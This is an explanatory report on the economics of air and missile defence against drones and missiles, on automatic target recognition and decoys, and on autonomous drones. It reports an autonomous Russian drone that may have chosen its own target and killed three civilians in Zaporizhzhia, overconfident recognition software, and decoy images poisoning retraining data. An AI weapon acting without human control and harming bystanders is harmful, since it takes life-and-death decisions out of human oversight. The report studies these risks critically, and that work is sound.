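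Attack drone prices are much less certain. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* collects estimates for the Shahed from $20,000 to $80,000 and uses $35,000. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian military intelligence puts the Russian-built version at about $70,000. Phenomenal World (2026) calls the usual methods of estimating these prices unscientific. That criticism has some basis, since the $80,000 figure came from one analyst's inspection of a captured drone.

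| Weapon | Approximate unit price |
|---|---|
| Shahed attack drone | $20,000 to $80,000 |
| Round for an air-defence gun | $50 |
| Interceptor drone | From $15,000 |
| AIM-9X, a short-range missile | Just over $1 million |
| PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor | $3.9 million |
| SM-6, launched from ships | $5.3 million |
| THAAD interceptor | $15.5 million |
| SM-3, launched from ships against ballistic missiles | $28.7 million |

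There is no comparably well-sourced price for the Gerbera decoy or for Iran's ballistic missiles. The Gerbera is made of foam and plywood, so it is presumably cheaper than a Shahed. The Council on Foreign Relations says a Shahed costs a fraction of the price of a ballistic missile.

One PAC-3 costs about 111 times as much as the $35,000 Shahed it is fired at. The multiple is 49 at the highest estimate of the drone's price and 195 at the lowest, so the defender spends far more than the attacker on any of these estimates. A $15,000 interceptor drone would cost less than the Shahed, if it hit.

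The price of a drone also understates what the attacker pays per target hit. From September 2022 to December 2024, about 90% of the Shaheds in CSIS's data failed to reach their targets, so Russia spent roughly $350,000 per hit. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* puts the hit rate at 15 to 20% in late 2025, which would cut the cost to between $175,000 and $233,000 at the same unit price. But the earlier data don't separate Shaheds from decoys. If 40 of every 100 drones were unarmed decoys and 10 of the 100 hit a target, the armed drones had a hit rate of 17%, and Russia spent less than $350,000 per hit because the decoys were cheaper.

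### How many interceptors to fire at one target

As in the assignment formula, a target survives n independent shots with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is one interceptor's chance of destroying it. Firing n shots costs n times the price of one interceptor.

| PAC-3s fired together | Target survives if p = 0.9 | Target survives if p = 0.7 | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | $3.9 million |
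| 2 | 1% | 9% | $7.8 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | $11.7 million |

Each extra interceptor fired at a target costs the same as the one before but reduces the target's chance of survival by less. If each interceptor independently has a 90% chance of destroying the target, the first cuts the target's chance of survival by 90 percentage points and the second by 9, so the second costs ten times as much per point. A crew may still want to fire the second if the target is a ballistic missile heading for a city.

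A crew can avoid firing most of the second interceptors by checking the result of the first shot before firing again. At p = 0.9, it fires an average of 1.1 interceptors per target instead of 2, and each target still has only a 1% chance of surviving. Over 100 targets, that saves an average of 90 PAC-3s, or about $350 million. The crew has time to check between shots against a propeller drone, but often not against a fast missile.

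Crews in the 2026 Iran war sometimes fired far more than two interceptors at a target. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary published by the London defence institute, refers to 10 or 11 interceptors used on one missile and eight Patriots on one drone. Eight PAC-3s cost $31 million. If each interceptor had a 90% chance of a kill and the misses were independent, the drone would have about one chance in 100 million of surviving all eight, so a crew that knew those odds would have no reason to fire that many. More likely the interceptors had much worse odds, they missed for a shared reason such as a bad track, or the crew couldn't see the results. The commentary links the waste to damaged sensors, as Iran had hit at least a dozen radars and satellite terminals.

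### When an uncertain target is worth an interceptor

For a single object and a single interceptor, the rule is to fire when

q × p × V > c

- q is the probability that the object is a real weapon.
- p is the probability that the interceptor destroys it.
- V is the damage a real weapon would be expected to do.
- c is the price of the interceptor plus the value of keeping it for later.

The left side is the damage that firing prevents on average. Putting V in dollars is uncomfortable when the drone may be heading for a block of flats, but any crew that holds fire to save interceptors has in effect set a limit on V.

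Rearranging the rule gives q = c/(pV), the minimum probability that the object is real for firing to make sense. With a $500,000 interceptor that won't be needed later, p = 0.9 and V = $5 million, q is about 11%. Above that threshold the crew should fire even if it thinks the object is probably a decoy, so a decoy can draw fire without fooling the crew.

A raid of 60 armed drones and 40 decoys is a realistic example. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). The Ukrainian air force's spokesman has given the same 60 to 40 split, as reported in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

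Suppose a base is attacked by 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, and a classifier flags 95% of the armed drones and 20% of the decoys. The base then fires at 57 armed drones and 8 decoys, or 65 objects instead of 100, and does not fire at the other 3 armed drones. Each interceptor costs $500,000 and has a 90% chance of hitting.

| | Fire at everything | Fire at flagged objects |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors fired | 100 | 65 |
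| Cost | $50 million | $32.5 million |
| Armed drones destroyed, on average | 54 | 51.3 |
| Armed drones that get through | 6 | 8.7 |
| Cost per armed drone destroyed | $0.93 million | $0.63 million |

The filter saves $17.5 million but lets through 2.7 more armed drones on average, because it leaves three alone and the interceptors would have missed some of those anyway. That is a saving of about $6.5 million for each extra armed drone that gets through. The filter is worth using if an armed drone would do less damage than that; otherwise, the base should fire at everything. The firing rule gives the same threshold, because 3 of the 35 unflagged objects are armed, which makes q about 8.6%.

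The cost per armed drone destroyed falls by about a third in both cases, even when the extra damage outweighs the saving. A company could truthfully quote that figure when selling such a classifier to a base protecting a power station, even though it would be the wrong tool for that base. The calculation also assumes that decoys that get through do no damage, although some carry explosives.

If the base can instead send a $15,000 interceptor drone at each of the 35 unflagged objects, and half the interceptors miss, it spends $525,000 to destroy an average of 1.5 more armed drones. That is worth doing if each armed drone would cause more than $350,000 of damage. Cheap interceptors therefore make it much less important to tell armed drones from decoys.

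The classifier is barely worth having when interceptors are plentiful, but it matters much more when they are scarce. If the base has only 65 interceptors and can't tell armed drones from decoys, it will fire at about 39 armed drones and 26 decoys, and about 25 armed drones will get through. With the classifier, 8.7 get through, about 16 fewer.

### How many interceptors the wars used

Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the 12-day war of June 2025. Besides Israel's own interceptors, the United States reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s. These figures come from officials and news reports. The blog Arms Control Wonk gave a much lower THAAD count of at least 39, and at least 34 for Israel's Arrow-3s. Even 39 is more than the 32 THAAD interceptors the Pentagon planned to buy in the following budget year.

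Two defence officials said the SM-3 interceptors may have destroyed fewer targets than expected, according to The War Zone's *150 THAAD Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S. During Iran’s Barrages*. However, a Navy officer involved in the review thought it was too early to judge.

The 2026 war used far more. The table gives CSIS's estimates of US stocks and of what US forces fired in the first 39 days. The summer figures, from the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon pushes defense companies to boost weapons production* (2026), also cover the fighting after the April ceasefire.

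| Interceptor | Before the war | Fired in 39 days | Left in summer 2026 | Made or due per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060 to 1,430 | 759 to 827 | About 650, half for allies |
| THAAD | 360, later revised to 452 | 190 to 290 | 234 to 278 | 96, some for allies |
| SM-3 | 410 | 130 to 250 | No estimate | 66 due in 2026 |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | 190 to 370 | No estimate | About 125 |

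The stocks are classified, so all of these figures are reconstructed from budget documents and leaks. The uncertainty is largest for THAAD. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cites both a CNN report that the military used nearly 80% of its THAAD interceptors and a CSIS estimate of up to 48%. Much of the gap may come from the assumed starting stock, since 290 interceptors are 81% of 360 but only 64% of 452. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), US officials said they had fired more than 200 in defence of Israel, roughly half the total. That fits the higher starting figure better.

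US forces fired about 31 Patriot interceptors a day, while the factory builds fewer than two a day for all customers. At that rate, the remaining stock would last less than four weeks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) notes that US and allied forces together fired at least 1,700 in five weeks, nearly three years of output.

More money won't rebuild interceptor stocks quickly. According to Park in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, the Army asked for 3,203 Patriot and 857 THAAD interceptors in its 2027 budget, and the first of them should arrive in mid-2029. Lockheed Martin has seven-year contracts worth $58.6 billion for Patriot and $35.3 billion for THAAD, and plans to raise yearly output to 2,000 Patriot and 400 THAAD interceptors. Park still expects both stocks to take three years or more to recover. He thinks the United States has enough for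 any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the danger is a war in the western Pacific before the stocks recover.

### Comparing the interceptor with the damage it prevents

Many air defence specialists think the cost-exchange ratio is the wrong measure. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* discusses the often-quoted case of the US Navy firing $2 million missiles at $2,000 Houthi drones in the Red Sea. The missiles were protecting the warships themselves and merchant ships on a route that carried about a tenth of the world's seaborne trade. Captains also had to use the weapons they had loaded in port, which they had chosen for the most dangerous threats.

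Using a cheaper defence could also be risky. The destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile with its Phalanx gun, using ammunition that probably cost less than the missile, but only after the missile had come within a mile of the $2 billion ship.

Peter Mitchell, an air defence officer writing for the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, makes the same case about cities. He argues that the cost of an interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents. Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night in October 2024. If a tenth had reached cities, he points out, 20 warheads of 750 kg would have exploded there.

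The firing rule supports them because it includes the damage, V, but not what the attacker paid. A $4 million interceptor that stops a $35,000 drone from destroying a $100 million radar is a very good purchase. In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022) objects on similar grounds to an old test for missile defence called "cost effective at the margin". Under this test, a defence isn't worth building if the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. Costlow adds that the test assumes the attacker knows the true ratio and is confident in it.

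But the argument is weaker when the defender can't replace what it fires. Suppose a drone would do $5 million of damage and the only available weapon is a PAC-3 with a 90% chance of stopping it. Firing prevents an average of $4.5 million of damage and costs $3.9 million, a gain of $600,000, so the crew should fire if it can get another interceptor tomorrow. But suppose a ballistic missile that would do $50 million of damage may arrive before the next delivery. Using the interceptor on that missile would gain $41.1 million by the same calculation, so the crew should save it if there is more than about a 1.5% chance of needing it.

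It is right to compare an interceptor's cost with the damage it prevents, but the comparison has to include damage from later attacks. Otherwise, almost every shot looks justified until the interceptors run out. A decoy that draws an interceptor in the first week may cause damage in the fourth, when a missile gets through because no interceptors are left. The cost-exchange ratio helps predict this because it roughly indicates which side will run out first.

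Armed forces already ration interceptors this way. Mitchell writes that Israel let some less destructive missiles through in October 2024 to conserve interceptors. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low stocks may force American and allied crews to take more risks, with no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. Firing one interceptor instead of two at each of 100 missiles would save 100 interceptors, but it would raise the expected number of missiles that get through from 1 to 10 at p = 0.9, and from 9 to 30 at p = 0.7.

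### Guns, jammers, interceptor drones and lasers

Guns are the cheapest proven option. RUSI's guest authors estimate that coalition forces fired about 509,500 rounds from air-defence guns in the first 16 days of the 2026 war. The ammunition cost around $25 million, compared with at least $19 billion for missile interceptors. At about $50 a round, a 200-round burst costs $10,000. The estimate doesn't include how many drones the guns hit, so the cost per kill can't be calculated from it. Each gun also protects only a small area, so a city would need a great many. The supply of ammunition is limited too, because its propellant and explosives come from the same few American plants that supply the missiles.

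Jamming costs almost nothing per drone. It blocks or fakes the satellite signals that a Shahed uses to navigate, so the drone drifts off course. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming stopped nearly half the drones on some nights, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (Geran is the Russian name for the Shahed). Ukraine's overall interception rate against these drones rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% that May. An apparent Russian technical report attributes the rise to a fault in a new anti-jamming antenna, but the Gerans may not have carried that antenna, so jamming may not explain the whole rise.

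Russia has responded by adding elements to its drones' antennas, from 4 in 2023 to up to 16 by 2025. An antenna with four elements can cancel interference from three directions, and one with eight can cancel it from seven, so the defender needs more jammers, placed further apart. Many drones now also carry cameras and radio links that let an operator steer them, so jamming the satellite signal alone may not be enough.

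Interceptor drones start at about $15,000, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for missile defence. Their cost per kill is uncertain without an independently measured hit rate, but even if two in three missed, it would be $45,000 at that price, about the price of a Shahed.

Speed is the bigger problem. An interceptor drone flying at 80 m/s can overtake a propeller-driven Shahed at 50 m/s, so if it misses it can turn round and try again. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4, introduced in 2026, reaches about 139 m/s. The interceptor can still meet it head-on, but if it misses it can't catch up. Starting 10 km apart, the two would meet in 46 seconds, compared with 77 for a Shahed, which also leaves less time to tell whether the drone is a decoy. Russia has fitted some Gerans with air-to-air missiles to shoot down interceptors and others with dummy missiles,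 so defenders now also have to tell whether a drone's weapons are real.

Lasers have the lowest advertised price per shot. Mitchell says Israel's Iron Beam and the US Navy's HELIOS are meant to cost less than $10 a shot. That covers only the energy. If a laser cost $20 million and destroyed 200 drones in its lifetime, each kill would cost $100,000. According to a RUSI guest article, the coalition has used lasers in the Iran war, but the article gives no results.

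A laser also has to hold its beam on one drone until it burns through, and cloud or dust weakens the beam. Suppose a laser can fire at drones between 5 km and 1 km away, and needs 5 seconds to destroy each one and 2 seconds to switch to the next. A propeller drone spends 80 seconds in that zone, so one laser could stop 11 of them if they arrived together. It could stop only four jet-powered drones, which cross the zone faster. Stopping 100 propeller drones that arrived together would take ten such lasers, all in the right place and in clear weather.

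### Where AI guidance lowers the cost per kill

The average cost of destroying a target is the price of an interceptor divided by its chance of hitting. Better guidance raises that chance but may also raise the price. If a $15,000 interceptor drone hits half the time, each kill costs $30,000. Spending another $1,000 on a camera and small computer, so that the drone can steer itself through the last seconds, lowers the cost per kill if the hit rate rises above about 53%. At 75%, the cost per kill falls to about $21,000.

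The saving is much larger if the interceptor drone is backed up by a Patriot PAC-3 missile, fired only if the drone misses. If an extra $1,000 of guidance raises the drone's hit rate from 50% to 75%, the average cost of defending against each incoming drone falls from about $1.97 million to about $0.99 million, nearly all of it for PAC-3s. More importantly, the number of PAC-3s used is halved. An army could measure how much the guidance improves the hit rate by flying the same interceptor with it switched on and off, against the same kind of drone.

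AI can also save money by choosing a cheaper weapon. Defense One reports that Lieutenant General Gainey's plan for software that selects interceptors automatically also covers jammers and other methods that fire nothing. It also reports that US forces have shown they can handle current numbers of drones and missiles, but rely increasingly on expensive missiles. Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf described the coalition's air defences as "firing thoughtlessly", according to a guest article published by RUSI. If eight Patriots were fired at one drone, even simple software that proposed a gun or an interceptor drone first could have saved tens of millions of dollars, provided that one was in range.

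These savings are mostly confined to drones. Software can't make a $15,000 drone fast enough to hit a ballistic missile, and if a PAC-3 already hits nine times in ten, raising its hit rate to 95% would cut the cost per kill by only about 5%. Faster checking after each shot might save more, because it could let a crew fire one interceptor and wait for the result instead of firing two together. That works only if sensors can detect the result before the missile is too close for a second shot. Otherwise the defender needs more interceptors, and the biggest constraint on making them is the supply of solid rocket motors, according to Gulf News.

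## Recognising real and fake targets on the ground

Decoys on the ground are meant to deceive the attacker. An air force that bombs a wooden missile launcher wastes a guided weapon and may also wrongly count a real launcher as destroyed. Analysts once searched for targets entirely by eye. Automatic target recognition software now helps them by assigning an image or other sensor reading to a class of target, such as "tank" or "launcher".

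### From an image to a label

Developers train a neural network on images in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and named it, and the network learns to reproduce those boxes and names. The war in Ukraine has produced many such images. Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage to its labelled library, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), which cites DefenseScoop.

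The network finds the patches of a new image that probably contain a vehicle (detection) and sorts them into classes (classification), often in a single pass. To classify a patch, it gives the patch a score for every class it was trained on, and the scores add up to 100%. The highest is the confidence score. If it exceeds a threshold that someone set beforehand, the software reports the object.

Suppose the images contain 100 launchers and 1,900 lorries. With the confidence threshold at 50%, the software might label 90 of the launchers and 95 of the lorries as launchers, so about half its reports are wrong. With the threshold at 90%, it might label 60 launchers and 10 lorries as launchers. Six in seven reports are then right, but the software has missed 40 launchers. An analyst who will check every report can work with the lower threshold, but if a drone attacks whatever passes the threshold,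 each false report leads to an attack on a lorry.

The type of sensor affects which mistakes are likely. In an ordinary photograph where each pixel covers 30 cm, a 7 m tank is about 23 pixels long, and a wooden copy with the right outline can look the same. Cloud and darkness hide both. Infrared cameras work at night and show whether an engine is warm, but a tank that has been parked all day may be no warmer than the ground. Around dawn and dusk, the tank and the ground often reach the same temperature, and the tank can disappear from the image.

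Imaging radar works through cloud and in the dark. The aircraft combines echoes from along its flight path, which gives a much sharper picture than its small antenna could produce from one position. A tank shows up as a group of bright points where metal corners reflect the beam, and the pattern can change when the tank turns by a few degrees, so the network needs examples from many directions. Moving vehicles also appear in the wrong place. If the aircraft flies at 200 m/s and images ground 50 km to the side, a lorry approaching at 5 m/s appears more than a kilometre from its true position.

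### What a score of 94% means

A score is well calibrated if, of all the objects that receive 94%, 94 in 100 really are what the label says. Networks don't achieve this automatically. They first produce a raw number z for each class and then convert it with a standard formula:

score for class k = e^(zk) / Σj e^(zj)

If "tank" gets a raw number 2.75 higher than "lorry" and there are no other classes, the score for "tank" is 94%. The formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that modern networks tended to be overconfident. They also found that a simple way to correct this is to divide all the raw numbers by one constant, chosen by checking the scores against images the network hasn't trained on. If the constant is 2, the gap shrinks to 1.375 and the score falls to 80%. The network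 still picks the same label, so it makes the same mistakes, but its scores are a better guide to how often it makes them.

Even a repaired score is valid only for a mix of objects similar to the one used to calibrate it. Suppose the developers used equal numbers of tanks and lorries. A score of 94% then means that the reading is about 16 times more likely to come from a tank than from a lorry. On a road where only one vehicle in 20 is a tank, Bayes' rule gives a 45% chance that the same reading comes from a tank. If half of the apparent tanks in the area are inflatable copies that look identical to the sensor, the chance of a real one is about 23%, although the screen would still show 94%.

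### Tests outside the training conditions

The US Air Force found a large gap of this kind in an experimental program for detecting missiles. Developers had trained it on images from one sensor, which viewed a single missile at a slant, and testers then gave it images from another, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One reported in 2021 that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own estimate was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, was more worried by the misplaced confidence than by the errors. That is reasonable, because an analyst can allow for errors if the tool reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

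Weather can have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Both results are old for this field and newer networks probably do better, but they would still need snow, or something very like it, in their training images.

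As with simulated warheads, very high scores in research papers often come from tests that closely resemble the training data. Many researchers working on radar images of vehicles use a public collection from the 1990s that covers ten types of vehicle, most of them Soviet. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016) reported 99% accuracy on it in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*. But the training and test images came from the same sites, with the radar at 17 degrees above the horizontal for training and 15 degrees for testing. Other researchers have since shown that a network can often identify the vehicle from the surrounding ground alone, which would not work at other sites.

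People can also deliberately disguise themselves or their equipment. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a trial in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect walking US Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, which all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed the box moving. Russia covered the wings of parked bombers with car tyres, and in 2024 a senior technology official at US Central Command said that this made the aircraft hard for many image-recognition models to identify.

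Retraining on recent images should help with all of these, but it also gives the enemy another way to deceive the software. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that camouflage and deception can distort the data from which a weapon keeps learning. If an air force bombs 50 wooden launchers, records them as real and adds the images to its training set, the next version of the software will be more likely to mistake wooden launchers for real ones.

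### Counting wrecks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, partly to stop Serbian forces in Kosovo. The Serbs built fake artillery pieces from black logs and old truck wheels, and stretched plastic sheeting across a river to imitate a bridge. NATO aircraft usually stayed above about 4,600 m to avoid air defences, so pilots had to tell real targets from fake ones at that height.

How much real equipment they destroyed is still in dispute:

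| | NATO's first estimate | NATO's review, September 1999 | Wrecks found on the ground, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | About 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | About 450 | 389 | 20 |

The last column comes from Barry and Thomas (2000), who reported in *The Kosovo Cover-Up* that the US Air Force had suppressed its own investigators' findings. The Pentagon denied this. NATO's review had also used cockpit video, satellite images and witnesses. According to the review, the Serbs had removed many wrecks before anyone could count them.

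That argument is partly convincing, so 14 tanks is better read as a minimum than as the total. But NATO's count relied heavily on images taken from above, and the decoys looked most convincing from that angle. Decoys also can't explain the whole gap, since a pilot may miss a real tank, and two pilots may claim the same one. None of this involved machine learning, but software trained on the pilots' records would have reproduced their errors.

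### Wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine

Ukraine used wooden copies of HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher, soon after the first real ones arrived in 2022. In August of that year, the Washington Post reported that the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. The figure came from a Ukrainian official, who had an interest in making the decoys sound effective. But a US diplomat pointed out that Russia was claiming to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

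Better decoys imitate a target's radar or heat signature as well as its shape. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest has built copies of howitzers from scrap, including old sewage pipes, for less than $1,000 each. Their metal gives a radar echo that wood doesn't. The Czech firm Inflatech makes inflatable tanks and launchers from materials that imitate both heat and radar signatures, at prices from about $10,000 to $100,000. A few soldiers can put one up in about ten minutes and move it later, which matters if the enemy is watching for vehicles that stay in one place.

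A good decoy can be useful even if the enemy eventually recognises it. While a reconnaissance drone spends 20 minutes circling an inflatable launcher, it isn't searching for the real one.

### Iran's dummy launchers

In the 2026 war, the United States had far better sensors than NATO had in 1999 but faced much the same problem. US intelligence reports described many dummy launchers in Iran, and analysts were unsure how many of the launchers hit were real, according to Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report of 3 April. Iranian crews were also repairing underground bunkers and silos, sometimes within hours. American officials admitted that they did not have an accurate count of Iran's launchers before the war, according to Shorouk News' *نيويورك تايمز*, which draws on the same reporting.

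Not knowing how many launchers Iran began with, or how many of the destroyed objects were dummies, would each make the damage hard to estimate. Suppose strikes destroyed 300 objects that looked like launchers and Iran began with 400 real ones. Iran would have 175 launchers left if a quarter of the 300 were dummies, and 325 if three quarters were. If Iran began with 500, the range would be 275 to 425. More photographs of the wreckage would narrow the range only if a burnt dummy looked different from a burnt launcher.

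The White House said that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90%, a measure that dummies can't distort. The fall is evidence that the strikes had some effect, but crews who are hiding or saving missiles also fire less. CNN reported that about half the launchers remained. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports Western assessments that Iran had dispersed its launchers and kept moving them between sites. In November, בן ארי (2026), in *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put Iran's remaining stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of what it had before the war, though Iran can't fire them without working launchers.

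It isn't publicly known whether people or software chose the dummies that US and Israeli forces bombed as targets, so the episode is weak evidence about AI in particular. It is much better evidence that nobody could reliably tell dummies from real targets from above.

The stories about painted aircraft are more doubtful. On 4 March the Israeli military published a video of a strike on an Iranian aircraft, and social media users claimed that the target was a picture on the ground because its rotor blades seemed to stay in place after the explosion. Another post claimed that Iran had used thermal paint to imitate F-14 fighters. NDTV (2026) reports these claims, but several experts it cites consider it almost impossible for ordinary paint to produce the heat signature and shadow seen in the video. NDTV also says it couldn't confirm a claim that Iran had bought more than 900,000 inflatable decoys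 from China.

The experts' objection makes physical sense. Dark paint warms up in sunlight, so a painted outline can appear in an infrared image, but it won't reproduce a hot engine. A painted shadow also doesn't move with the sun. A camera looking from 30 degrees off the vertical would see the top of a real 4 m tail displaced by about 2.3 m from its base, a shift that a flat painting wouldn't produce. These checks could expose a painting only if someone made them, so they don't prove that no pilot was ever fooled.

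### What gives a decoy away

Most of the useful checks need extra observations, and some of them take a long time. The times here are rough:

| Check | What it can reveal | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, infrared and ordinary images together | A weak radar echo or a missing heat source | Seconds if one aircraft carries all three sensors; hours if a satellite has to pass |
| Views from several angles | Paintings and wrong proportions | Minutes for a circling drone |
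| Heat over time | An engine that warms up or cools down | An hour or more |
| Movement | A vehicle that drives away | Anything up to days |
| Comparison with older images | Fresh tracks, supply lorries, an object that never moves | Seconds, if the older images exist |

Software can help most by comparing thousands of old images with new ones, which it can do far faster than a team of analysts. It can also combine weak clues from different sensors, as with warheads in space, provided the sensors covered the same place. The attacker learns less from each check if the decoy has a heater, a metal skin and a crew who move it at night.

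Waiting also gives real launchers a chance to leave. Suppose an air force has found ten apparent launchers, five of them dummies, and every bomb it drops hits. If it bombs all ten at once, it uses ten bombs and destroys five real launchers. If it watches for half an hour first, two of the real launchers might drive off. With a check that correctly identifies 90% of each type, it would then use an average of 3.2 bombs and destroy an average of 2.7 real launchers. Watching therefore saves 6.8 bombs but leaves 2.3 more real launchers intact, which is worthwhile only if destroying a launcher matters less than saving about three bombs.

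Waiting for more images does little harm when a launcher is trapped in a collapsed tunnel, but it can easily be a mistake when the launcher is about to fire at a city. In both cases the delay comes from collecting images, so an officer would barely shorten it by approving the strike in one second instead of sixty.

### Drones without a radio link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Jamming can drown out the signal, and hills or buildings can block it just as the drone dives towards its target. One solution is for the pilot to choose the target while the picture is still good, after which software holds the drone on course for the last stretch. Both sides have used this "last mile" guidance in several drone models (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

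Other drones need a pilot for less of the flight. The Russian V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukraine jams satellite navigation so effectively, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Once such a drone reaches the right area, it can run a recognition network on each video frame. When an object of the right class scores above the threshold, the drone steers to keep it in the centre of the picture until it hits.

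A drone can run target recognition on a small onboard computer. One Russian drone shot down in the Sumy region carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin module capable of 67 trillion operations a second. A small recognition network needs roughly 10 to 30 billion operations per image, so the module can examine many frames a second even if it runs far below its maximum speed. Identifying targets correctly is the harder problem, because no analyst is there to reject a bad match.

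### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case of a weapon that may have chosen its own target in this way. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. That day, the regional governor said the drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station and damaged cars, according to Glavcom's *Російський дрон вдарив по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. Kramer's later investigation for The New York Times found that it had crashed into a wall on its way to the station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that it had failed to get round a building.

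The evidence that nobody was steering the fatal drone is fairly strong. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules inside two other drones that hadn't exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The newspaper didn't show wreckage from the fatal drone.

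The evidence that the drone selected a target is less direct. A drone with no antenna could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, and the Nvidia module could be for navigation. The case for target selection therefore depends mainly on the software. Ukrainian specialists say that the module was unencrypted and that its code showed which objects the drone had learned to attack, including propane tanks. If they are right, the drone could choose targets. Its target in the last seconds still has to be inferred, because it hit a wall.

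Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Nothing published so far supports the stronger claim that the software chose to attack these people. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the system had trained in virtual reality. Networks that learn from simulated scenes often do worse in real ones, but no one has shown that a recognition error caused the crash.

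Zaporizhzhia is a little over ten kilometres from the front, and a drone flying 15 km at 25 m/s would take ten minutes. In the last minute, a pilot with a working video link could have noticed people beside the pumps and turned away. The attack had no physical deadline either, since a petrol station can't move. Slow human thinking therefore doesn't explain why the drone had no pilot. Russia hasn't explained the design, but a drone without a radio has no control link to jam, and its launch crew doesn't have to transmit signals that reveal the crew's position. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets themselves.

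### The claim about ten Ukrainian drones

Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who founded the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that about two years before, ten quadcopters had searched an area near Bakhmut, set to destroy whatever they recognised. The operators had no video during the search and could not stop the drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and that the results were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

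Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* adds that the drones flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes before switching to full autonomy, and that there is no recording of the attack. Without a recording, the inspection can confirm that soldiers died and a truck burned, but it can't easily establish which weapon was responsible on an active front. The date is also uncertain. Glavcom places the test during Ukraine's counter-offensive, and the main counter-offensive near Bakhmut was in 2023, three years before the interview.

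Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only for the last step. The article introduces the test with "if true", which seems right for a claim with one named source. A Ukrainian officer whose unit wasn't involved told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop. Meduza reports that Ukraine has separately acknowledged testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, with no known deaths.

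In Kokhanovskyy's account, the operators lost contact once the drones reached the search area. They could no longer see a picture or send orders, so thinking faster wouldn't have helped. Some pilots on both sides avoid that problem by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot can watch the target until impact or turn away at the last moment. However, the drone has to carry the spool, which limits its range and how much explosive it can carry, and the cable can snag or break on the way.

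## How AI changes the preparation of air strikes

The people who prepare a planned air strike make most of their decisions at desks, days or even years before anyone fires. AI now does much of that desk work, so the same staff can prepare far more strikes. Someone has to decide how much of the saved time to spend checking them.

### Deliberate and fleeting targets

Air forces call a target deliberate if staff choose and review it in advance. Most deliberate targets are fixed, such as headquarters, bridges and radar stations. A fleeting target, such as a lorry carrying a missile launcher, appears or moves too late for that process. US forces attack such targets through dynamic targeting, the faster process they used against Saddam Hussein in 2003.

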